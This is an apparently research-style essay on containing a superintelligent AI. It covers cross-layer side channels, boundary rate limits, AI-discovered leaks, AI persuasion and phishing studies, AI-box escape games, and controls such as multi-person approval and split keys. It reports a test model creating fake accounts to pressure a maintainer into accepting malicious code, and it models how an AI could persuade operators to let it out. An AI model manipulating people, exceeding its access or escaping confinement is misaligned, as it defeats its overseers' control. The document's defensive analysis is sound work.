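Ruthenis contrasts two mindsets. A "mathematician" treats each layer as roughly sound and tries to secure it on its own terms, for example by writing provably secure code or training staff to resist manipulation. A "hacker" assumes that every layer leaks, including the tools defenders use to patch the leaks. Ruthenis thinks the hacker is right. The contrast comes from Gwern, who imagines a mathematician making a program more and more abstract until it is obviously correct, while a hacker translates it into its most concrete form to look for a way to break it.

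The central claim is that an attack across several layers may not look like an attack in any one of them. In Ruthenis's example, a program on an air-gapped server leaks a secret by making the hard drive produce a pattern of sounds, which a nearby microphone picks up. A software reviewer sees a program using a disk, and a hardware reviewer sees an unmodified server and a microphone that isn't connected to it. Both might approve what they see without noticing the leak.

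Researchers have demonstrated this attack, which they call DiskFiltration. According to Slashdot's *New Air-Gap Jumper Covertly Transmits Data in Hard-Drive Sounds*, the sound comes from the mechanical arm that moves across the disk, and the range is about six feet. Ruthenis's post wrongly attributes the sound to changes in the drive's rotation speed.

Ruthenis argues that a careful mathematician who secured all the layers of a system would still look for attacks within each layer and miss those that make sense only across several. This is a reply to the objection that such a mathematician should do as well as a hacker, since any attack on one layer has to start from another. Ruthenis concludes that it is "near straight-up impossible" for anyone short of a superintelligence to secure a nontrivially complicated system against a superintelligent attack.

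The argument works well against layer-by-layer review. Hertzbleed is a good example, because the encryption software ran in constant time and the processor managed its power as designed. But the conclusion goes much further than the argument supports. The hard drive's message travels as sound in air, which is on MIRI's list. Banning loudspeakers to keep computers quiet would not stop the attack, because the ban covers a device instead of a carrier. Soundproofing the server would stop it, even if nobody at the site knew that a hard drive could transmit anything.

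Gwern makes a more careful claim, that such back doors must exist "unless carefully engineered away", because the properties people rely on at a high level don't exist at lower levels. In Throwhammer, for example, the network card enforced the client's permission to read only certain memory, but permissions don't exist at the level of a capacitor losing its charge.

Proofs also depend on lower layers, as seL4's list of assumptions shows. *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (Schneier, 2026) makes a similar point about cryptography, where every step from the mathematics to a working, connected machine can introduce vulnerabilities. These dependencies are a reason to state what a proof assumes, but they don't imply that every assumption will fail.

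In a later post on the same page, Ruthenis expects current AI methods to produce unboundedly superhuman hacking but calls the peak of hacking "just not that scary". Ruthenis thinks such hacking could cause a global disaster but wouldn't end the world. Here Ruthenis is judging the consequences of hacking, not withdrawing the earlier claim about how hard systems are to secure.

### Fixing what crosses the boundary

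Defenders can reply that even a cross-layer attack has to pass through the machine's physical boundary. They can fix the rate, format and timing of messages there without knowing what is happening inside.

Suppose the pump controller can reach the network only through a simple separate device with its own clock and power supply. Once a second, the device sends one of two messages of equal length, "running" or "stopped". If a device sends r messages a second and chooses each from k possibilities, the greatest leak in bits per second is

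L = r × log₂ k.

Here r = 1 and k = 2, so the controller can leak at most one bit per second through that device. The same limit applies to speculative execution, changes in clock speed and effects nobody has discovered, provided the other paths are closed.

The defender has to count every possible message, including a third one, such as "no answer", that the device needs for when the controller crashes or misses a deadline. This raises the limit to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits per second. An attacker who had completely taken over the controller could send a 256-bit key in 162 seconds. At one report an hour, this would take almost seven days, and somebody might notice in that time that the reports didn't match what the pump was doing.

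The reply is weaker for incoming messages. A limit of ten requests a second stops Rowhammer, which depends on speed, but other effects can build up over years. Suppose each request makes the controller write to the same flash memory cell, which wears out after 100,000 writes. At ten requests a second, an attacker could destroy the cell in under three hours. A defender who didn't know about flash wear would have no reason to think this limit was too high.

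### Four remote attacks

The table applies the boundary reply to the four attacks that worked over a network. The last column is a judgement based on how each attack works, not an experimental result.

| Attack | Path used | Already listed? | Boundary control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetSpectre | timing of replies | yes, Brumley and Boneh used it in 2003 | send replies at fixed times |
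| Hertzbleed | timing of replies | yes, as above | fixed times for every reply that depends on the same chip |
| Throwhammer | permitted memory requests | yes, the owner opened it on purpose | limit the packet rate, which defeats the purpose of a fast network |
| Nethammer | ordinary incoming packets | yes, the owner opened it on purpose | limit the packet rate before traffic reaches the server |

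Four out of four is weaker evidence for the defender than it seems, because any attack over a network uses the network by definition. It would be stronger evidence if a defender could have chosen the right control before anyone discovered the attack.

It seems a defender could have blocked NetSpectre and Hertzbleed without knowing about speculative execution or frequency scaling. Lampson recommended in 1973 that the customer determine what a confined program sends through its covert channels. Both attacks measured reply times, so a defender who followed this advice and controlled when replies were sent would have blocked them.

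A defender would have needed some luck to be safe from Throwhammer and Nethammer before anyone had connected network traffic with Rowhammer. At the thresholds known in 2018, a server capped at 50,000 packets a second would have been safe from Nethammer, but one capped at a million might not have been. The owner of a busy server had no particular reason to choose the lower cap. The pump controller's cap is so low that it would have been safe even if its designer had not known about these attacks.

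### Attacks in practice

A common objection is that all this gives laboratory attacks too much credit. One commenter under Ruthenis's original post argues that computer security looks worse than it is because failed attacks give journalists no story and researchers no reward. The commenter adds that hardware attacks have such demanding requirements that people should assume they don't work in practice unless there is plenty of evidence from real targets. The commenter bases this view partly on anonymousaisafety's comment and admits that this means trusting a stranger's expertise.

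Nobody knows how many attempts failed for each published attack, so the published record probably makes the average computer look more vulnerable than it is. This bias matters less to whether a hardened machine can be broken at all, because one genuine success shows that an attack is possible.

The best-known attacks on isolated networks used easier routes, such as USB drives. Besides Stuxnet, a profile of Guri's work names Flame and agent.btz as malware that infected isolated systems. Governments have long invested in TEMPEST protection, which suggests they took emanations seriously too, but secrecy makes it hard to know how often anyone exploited them.

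Recent AI-assisted attacks have also exploited known weaknesses. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in such attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It found them faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks made without AI, but said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were noisy, so they were easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

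This is good news for most organisations but weak evidence about a hardened target, because attackers tend to choose the easiest route that works, and they have many easy ones. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, on weaknesses that owners have tolerated for far too long. Horne also said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month.

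Suppose that one target in 10,000 has closed every cheap route, and that attackers use an expensive hardware attack only when nothing else works. Even if the hardware attack always succeeded, it would account for only about one break-in in 10,000. The chance of finding no hardware attacks among 1,000 break-ins would be

(1 − 1/10,000)^1000 ≈ 90%.

If hardware attacks never worked, an investigator would be certain to find none, but finding none would be almost as likely if they did work. An investigator who finds none has therefore learned very little about whether they work. Side channels make this worse, because an attacker who only times replies may leave no evidence except some extra traffic.

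The superhuman hacker argument is about the targets that are rare in these statistics. Closing the easy routes changes what a determined attacker will try next. However, an attacker left with a difficult route may give up, so rarity does show that hardening discourages ordinary criminals.

The NCSC has also changed its assessment. It had earlier forecast that, up to 2027, AI would improve existing techniques rather than create new kinds of threat. On 1 December 2026, a week after its report on familiar weaknesses, the agency published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The test contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find a way in that its builders hadn't intended. Past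 attacks are now a poorer guide to what AI attackers can do, though this doesn't mean the models found a new physical effect.

### AI searches for new leaks

AI systems have started to find side channels that human researchers hadn't reported. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built SCAgent, a system that looks for leaks in iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Ordinary apps can read general iOS statistics about things like memory and network use, which change with what the phone's owner is doing.

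SCAgent uses a large language model to read the system's documentation and suggest measurements that might reveal something private. Because such models sometimes invent things, a second stage checks each suggestion in three ways:

1. It has to match how the documentation says the system behaves.
2. An app without special permissions has to be able to make the measurement.
3. The results have to differ measurably between the activities the attacker wants to tell apart.

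The system uses the rejected suggestions to guide its next attempts.

The search found 39 previously unreported measurements across 24 system interfaces. In tests with 100 apps and 100 websites, SCAgent correctly identified the open app 98.1% of the time and the website 96.7% of the time. When Xu and colleagues removed every channel that earlier iOS studies had reported, accuracy fell only to 95.0% for apps and 90.1% for websites. Random guessing would score 1%. Blocking all the known leaks would therefore have done very little to protect the owner's privacy.

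These results are the best evidence here that a list made by human experts can miss a lot. But the new entries are software interfaces, not hardware effects, and Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that directly measure power, radio noise or a processor's internal state. The attacker also needs an app on the phone. In terms of the three lists, SCAgent found many new ways for a program already on the machine to observe effects, but no new carrier.

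Researchers are building similar tools for hardware. *ProcReverser* (2026) uses several AI agents to reverse-engineer processors and look for vulnerabilities, and *uGen* (2026) uses agents to write demonstrations of attacks on processors' internal workings. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, says that a 2023 system called AgentSCA was the first to use a language-model agent for physical side-channel analysis. AgentSCA reads a description of the hardware, writes a script to probe it, and improves the script using statistics from each test. The survey concludes that agents like this reduce the expertise and money needed for such attacks.

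Automated searching is older than these agents. Xu and colleagues describe cache template attacks, published in 2015, which automatically found cache activity that revealed particular actions. The agents can also read documentation, propose an explanation and decide what to test next, which used to need an expert.

Defenders can use the same tools. The designer of a pump controller that never changes can spend months searching for leaks before installing it, while a phone maker has to search again after every update. Even so, a defender who relies on searching has to find every effect that matters, and an attacker needs only one that the defender missed. Limits at the boundary are valuable because they cap what can leave the machine even when the defender has missed an effect inside it.

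## Human operators and suppliers as a channel

Physical access, the last of MIRI's seven channels, covers people carrying things through the boundary. But people also read the machine's output, answer email and have permission to open doors. An attacker who can get a message to one of them may not need a flaw in the hardware or software.

Suppose an operator sees one of these two messages on a screen:

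- "The cooling has failed. Open the outer door or the hardware burns."
- "The cooling is working. Keep the outer door shut until next month."

Each message has 66 characters, or 528 bits at eight bits per character. A 5-kilobit-per-second channel would carry either one in about a tenth of a second, and a channel at the Orange Book's 1 bit per second would take just under nine minutes. The Shannon–Hartley theorem applies equally to both messages because it covers only how many different messages a receiver can tell apart, and Shannon deliberately left out what they mean.

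No formula gives the amount of persuasion that fits into a bit, so a defender can't choose a data rate and calculate that the operators are safe below it. A manipulative message still has to physically reach somebody, but a limit tight enough to block it would also block nearly everything the operators need to know. The defender can instead use evidence about how often people give in to persuasion.

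### Phishing trials

*Phishing* means sending a message that tricks someone into clicking a link, opening a file or giving away a password. *Spear phishing* tailors the message to the recipient, which used to take a person's time. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could tailor messages cheaply. The test covered a university's 7,741 employees and was part of the university's security training.

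The program searched the web for each email address, read the first five results, wrote a short profile of the person and then wrote them an email. This took about 45 seconds and cost three cents per person. Of the 3,310 employees sent one of these emails, 330 (10%) clicked the link. Generic emails had click rates of around 4%, whether a person or an AI wrote them. When a senior researcher spent seven minutes on each email, 24 of 99 recipients (24%) clicked.

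The comparison with generic emails probably makes the AI look slightly better than it was. Only people with some public information online got the personalised emails, and when people from that group got generic ones instead, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked. The university also set its spam filter to let every email through. On the other hand, the staff had received a phishing warning a week before the emails started, and the program used small open models well behind the best available.

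In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found that AI and human experts each got 54% of people to click, against 12% for a control email. But the experiment had only 101 participants in four groups, so if the groups were about equal in size, either 54% could easily be off by 20 percentage points. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people who rated AI-written spear phishing said in 36.9% of 1,436 ratings that they would open the link, though saying so is weaker evidence than clicking.

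A click rate of 10% is much worse for the defender than it sounds if one click is enough. With ten staff who each have an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Training helps, but not enough to rely on. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed an organisation's employees through a year of simulated attacks. The attacks' success rate dropped from 8.5% in January to around 4% by the end of the year, yet at least 35.5% of employees fell for at least one attack. New employees who were still settling in made up less than a tenth of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks.

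AI can help the defender here too. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, sort 381 emails into phishing and genuine. It classified 97.25% of them correctly and flagged no genuine emails, so its ten or so mistakes were all phishing emails that it let through.

Phishing trials mostly measure inattention, because clicking a link takes a second and feels harmless. An operator who opens a secure boundary knows that doing so matters, so experiments in which an AI has to change somebody's mind are a closer comparison.

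### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders so far. Three of its four experiments measured people's opinions on British political questions on a scale from 0 to 100. In most of the 16,088 text conversations in these three experiments, an AI system or a human persuader tried to change the other person's mind, and the rest were neutral chats for comparison. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

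The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then had eight hours of coaching, in which they could argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They still lost by 4.1 points. In a separate test, each participant got a £1 bonus to keep or give to Save the Children, and an AI raised more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

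A rate limit helps somewhat. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words every 92 seconds, roughly human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under that limit, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasion very well for both humans and AI. The accuracy of the claims made little difference, and participants mostly couldn't tell whether they were true.

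At six characters per word, including the space, the slower AI needed

55 × 6 × 8 / 92 ≈ 29 bits per second.

So a 29-bit channel is enough to argue as well as an elite debater, and MIRI's allowance of a few kilobits is more than a hundred times as large. At 1 bit per second, each of those messages would take 44 minutes, which would ruin most conversations but would not stop an attacker from sending one well-chosen sentence.

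Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to take actions such as signing a real petition with their own name and email address. In two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The AI versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and most of the effect on behaviour came from people who already supported the cause.

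That last result is partly good news for a defender, since it suggests that AI is better at getting people to do what they already favour than at changing their minds. An operator who firmly believes in keeping the boundary shut may be hard to persuade, but one who already thinks the rules are silly, or who badly wants to fix a broken machine, probably isn't.

An assistant that people consult voluntarily can influence them more easily than a stranger can. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose a book, and the share who picked a sponsored one ranged from 22% to 61% across the five versions of the experiment, compared with 20% if they had chosen at random. An operator who asks an AI system which of five repairs to try first is in a similar position.

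None of these participants broke a rule at work or risked their job, and signing a petition takes little effort and carries little risk. The effects on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points when the researchers asked again, typically ten months later. The experiments are strong evidence that current AI persuades strangers better than skilled humans do, but much weaker evidence of how often it could get a trained operator to do something forbidden. Nobody has measured a superhuman persuader.

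### The AI-box games

People who expect an AI to talk its way out of confinement often cite games much older than these experiments. In 2002 Yudkowsky twice played an AI locked in a computer, with a volunteer gatekeeper who could let it out. They typed to each other for at least two hours. The gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, stood to win $10 and $20 if they refused, but both let him out. He later played three more games for much higher stakes and won one.

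After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote rules for the experiment, some of which make the AI's job easier than it would be at a well-run site. The gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI, can't consult anyone and has to keep talking until the time is up. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that it has supplied one. Other rules make the AI's job harder. For example, the release has to be voluntary, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count.

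The players also promise never to reveal what they said. Yudkowsky's reason was that a sceptic who read the winning argument would insist that it wouldn't have worked on them. That worry is reasonable, but the secrecy means outsiders can't check whether the gatekeeper was persuaded by something that would also persuade a real operator, wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI, or just stopped taking the game seriously.

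Nobody knows how many games there have been, either. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes how a player who had been certain of winning gave in after about four hours to somebody they lived with. Several readers replied that they had played gatekeeper and won, and some of them had never reported it. Another offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could get past them. One reader pointed out that prisoners and guards play a version of this game every day and the prisoners nearly always lose. Somebody who works in a hospital system replied with two escapes from there.

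The games suggest that confident people can misjudge how well they would resist, which matters when an operator says that nothing could change their mind. But the games can't be used to estimate a success rate, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". One variation he suggested was a committee of gatekeepers who all have to agree.

### Requiring several people

Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND also want sensitive actions to need approval from several people, and secrets to be divided so that no one person has the whole thing. They accept that a capable AI might try to get round the controls by persuading or deceiving people, but they point out that persuasion is not assured and that every attempt risks detection.

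A divided secret is better than a rule, because rules can be bent. To split a key K among three people, a computer picks two random strings, S₁ and S₂, and calculates a third:

S₃ = K ⊕ S₁ ⊕ S₂.

Combining all three recovers K. Any two of them look random and reveal nothing about K, for the same reason that a message encrypted with a one-time pad reveals nothing. So even an operator whom the attacker has completely manipulated can't give away the key.

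Suppose each of three people has a 10% chance of giving in to an attempt, independently of the others. The chance that all three do is

0.1³ = 0.1%.

That looks safe until the attacker tries again. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

It is also generous to assume that the three people decide independently. They probably had the same training, have the same boss and look at the same screens, so a false alarm that convinces one may well convince the others. If 5% of messages would persuade everyone, the attacker's chance of success per attempt is at least 5%, even with a hundred people. After 14 attempts, the attacker would have a better than even chance of having succeeded at least once.

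Both calculations leave out RAND's other point, which is detection. Suppose that anyone who refuses has a 50% chance of reporting the attempt, and that the first report ends the attack. If s is the chance that an attempt succeeds and r is the chance that somebody reports it, then the chance that the attacker succeeds before being reported is

s / (s + r).

With three independent people, r is about 83%. The table shows how much difference this makes. Its right-hand column keeps each person's overall chance of giving in at 10%.

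| | Three independent people | 5% of messages persuade everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1,000 attempts, no reports | 63% | almost certain |
| Attempts until the first report | 0.12% | 6% |

Reporting helps the defender more here than a fourth or fifth approver would. Even if people report only 1% of the attempts they refuse, the attacker's overall chance in the independent case is under 4%. But this assumes that a report stops the attack. If the attacker is an AI system that the owner depends on, somebody has to be willing to switch it off because an operator had an odd conversation. People also report only what they recognise as an attempt, and they may not recognise one that looks like a routine maintenance request.

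If a key is divided among three people and all three shares are needed, losing one share loses the key. Engineers usually prevent this by making five shares, any three of which are enough. The attacker then needs only the three most persuadable people out of five. If each person independently has a 10% chance of being persuaded, the attacker's chance of getting the key rises from 0.1% to about 0.86%.

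### Barten's criticism

Otto Barten, whose Effective Altruism Forum commentary argued that attackers had already beaten most of RAND's safeguards, thinks the report is stronger on persuasion. He still doubts that the chance of persuasion succeeding can be made vanishingly small. He also questions whether anyone could realistically put layers of careful people around everything an AI might use as a weapon, from nuclear missiles and water supplies to self-driving cars. The repeated, thorough security reviews that RAND wants could take years, and defenders may not have that long if AI improves quickly.

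Researchers could answer the first doubt experimentally, at least for today's AI. Trained operators would work under real rules while an AI tried to persuade three of them to approve something forbidden, and the researchers would count how often all three agreed. Even if nobody ever gave in, it would take about 3,000 attempts to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. At two hours each for three operators, that is 18,000 hours, or about nine person-years of full-time work. A smaller version could measure whether people give in together or separately, which matters more than the exact rate for one person.

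To answer the objection about scale, the owners of dangerous systems would have to cut the number of people and connections that need guarding, since an experiment can't answer it. Barten suggests something like this. He wants fewer people with access to weapons and vital infrastructure, longer chains of people whom an attacker would have to convince, and close tracking of how well AI models manipulate people. His point about speed is the hardest to answer, because no test of this year's models can establish how persuasive next year's will be.

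### Stuxnet and the things people carry

An attacker doesn't have to persuade anybody if people already carry things across the boundary as part of their job. The classic example is Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted the industrial controllers that ran centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, which had no internet connection.

The makers of the Stuxnet worm seem to have started by infecting companies that worked in Iranian industry, then waited for someone to carry it into the centrifuge plant. Stuxnet could spread when a person just viewed the contents of an infected USB drive on a Windows computer. Once it reached the right controllers, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens kept showing normal readings. The engineer who carried it in probably broke no rule and noticed nothing, so closer scrutiny by colleagues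 wouldn't have helped much.

People can also bypass rate limits by carrying data on physical objects. A one-terabyte drive in a pocket holds 8 trillion bits, which would take about 51 years to pass through a 5-kilobit-per-second channel. The defender has to control what people bring in and take out, because there is no useful limit on how much data those objects can hold.

Banning removable drives closes the route Stuxnet used, but the hardware itself can still carry an attack. A supplier handles a machine before any boundary is in place, and can put a transmitter or a malicious instruction inside a part that passes every test. An attacker who persuades the supplier or infects its systems can do the same. Buying the same part from two suppliers and comparing how the parts behave helps against one dishonest supplier, unless both suppliers buy their chips from the same factory.

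Repairs keep reopening the question. Suppose a site has 10,000 parts and replaces 2% of them a year. That makes 200 deliveries, each with a technician and perhaps a laptop. If one delivery in a thousand brought in something hostile, the chance of at least one in a year would be

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

A site could store several years of spare parts before it opens. This avoids most later deliveries, but it is expensive and makes any flaw in that one large delivery much more serious. Old parts are also a problem, because a broken disk returned to the manufacturer under warranty may still hold data. A careful site therefore destroys the disk and buys a new one.

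### Software updates

Software updates are deliveries too, and for some systems they are much harder to avoid. A detector of rogue AI becomes outdated without updates, but each update gives attackers another way in. The LessWrong participant who raised this dilemma noted that attackers don't need to find a bug in the detector if they can hack the developers who send it new code.

A little algebra shows why there is no comfortable way out. Say that each update carries a risk u of letting the attacker in, and that the yearly risk from an out-of-date detector grows by a for every year since the last update. If the owner updates every T years, the average risk per year is

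R = u/T + aT/2.

Updating more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The best interval is T = √(2u/a), which gives R = √(2ua). If u is 0.1% and a is 1%, both invented figures, the owner should update about every five months, which leaves a risk of about 0.45% a year. Making each update four times safer would only halve that risk.

The risk is zero only if u or a is zero. For the pump controller, a is close to zero because water and pumps don't change, so its owner can install the software once and leave it alone. A detector of rogue AI has a large a, which gets larger the faster AI improves.

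The defender can influence u. A digital signature shows who approved an update, so if a device requires signatures from three people, a supply-chain attacker has to persuade all three. The signatures don't show that the update is safe. The device could also refuse any update without a machine-checked proof, for example that the new code never crashes or writes outside its own memory. But nobody can write down exactly what a rogue AI looks like, so no proof can guarantee that the updated detector will recognise one.

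Much of the code in an update also comes from strangers. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins on a test machine had slowed slightly, and traced the delay to a back door in XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems use. Somebody had spent more than two years winning the trust of its volunteer maintainer, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that he worked too slowly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in October that a model it was testing had made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, though no real-world harm resulted.

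### Narrowing what people can do

The other approach is to assume that people will sometimes give in, and to limit the harm when they do. The operator in the cooling example could follow a fixed procedure of ignoring messages about temperature and reading a separate thermometer that the machine can't alter. An attacker would then have to heat the room to make the operator respond.

An attacker who controls the machine might be able to overheat the room by giving the machine a lot of work, so the procedure should respond to heat by cutting the power instead of opening the door. The drawback is that the attacker can then shut the machine down at will, and any real fault that heats the room will shut it down too. Fixed procedures also work badly in emergencies that their authors didn't foresee, and a good persuader will always claim that the current situation is such an emergency.

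The main cost of a *two-person rule* is wages. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes just over four people working 40 hours each, and staffing two posts takes nine, not counting cover for holidays. Each of those nine people is also a target for phishing. Adding people makes the site safer only for actions that all of them have to approve, and it increases the risk from anything one person can do alone, such as opening an infected file on the office network.

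A mandatory delay is easier to impose. If opening the boundary takes three days from the first request, an attacker has to keep the operators persuaded for three days, during which they will sleep, talk to their families and possibly mention the request to someone who would question it. The persuasion experiments don't cover this period well, since they measured effects immediately after a conversation and then months later. Still, people signed the petitions within minutes of being asked, and many of them might not have done so the following week. The site can't use a delay for anything urgent, including necessary repairs.

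Designers can also build systems *without an override*. Nobody can talk an operator into sending a command the wrong way through a data diode, because no such command exists. An operator can still physically remove the diode, but that takes an hour of conspicuous work in front of a colleague instead of one keystroke. The drawback is that mistakes also become permanent. If the designers locked in the wrong limit, or the only people who can reach a key have died, even the people in charge can't fix the problem.

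The most direct measure against persuasion is to allow no free-text contact. If the machine can show its operators only one of 16 fixed status codes, each message carries 4 bits and can't contain an argument. The attacker can still send a false code, so the procedures still matter, but it can't flatter anyone, make up a story about a sick child or answer an objection. This restriction doesn't stop outsiders from writing to the staff at home. Czybik and colleagues needed only an email address, so it would help to keep operators' names off the site's web pages.

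The pump controller and many other industrial machines need no more than 16 codes, but an AI system that writes reports or gives advice is useless without free text. People could avoid reading some of its work by asking for answers that a simple program can check, such as mathematical proofs, and letting only the program's verdict through. This works for a growing share of mathematics and software, but an operator who wants to know why the cooling keeps failing has to read the answer.
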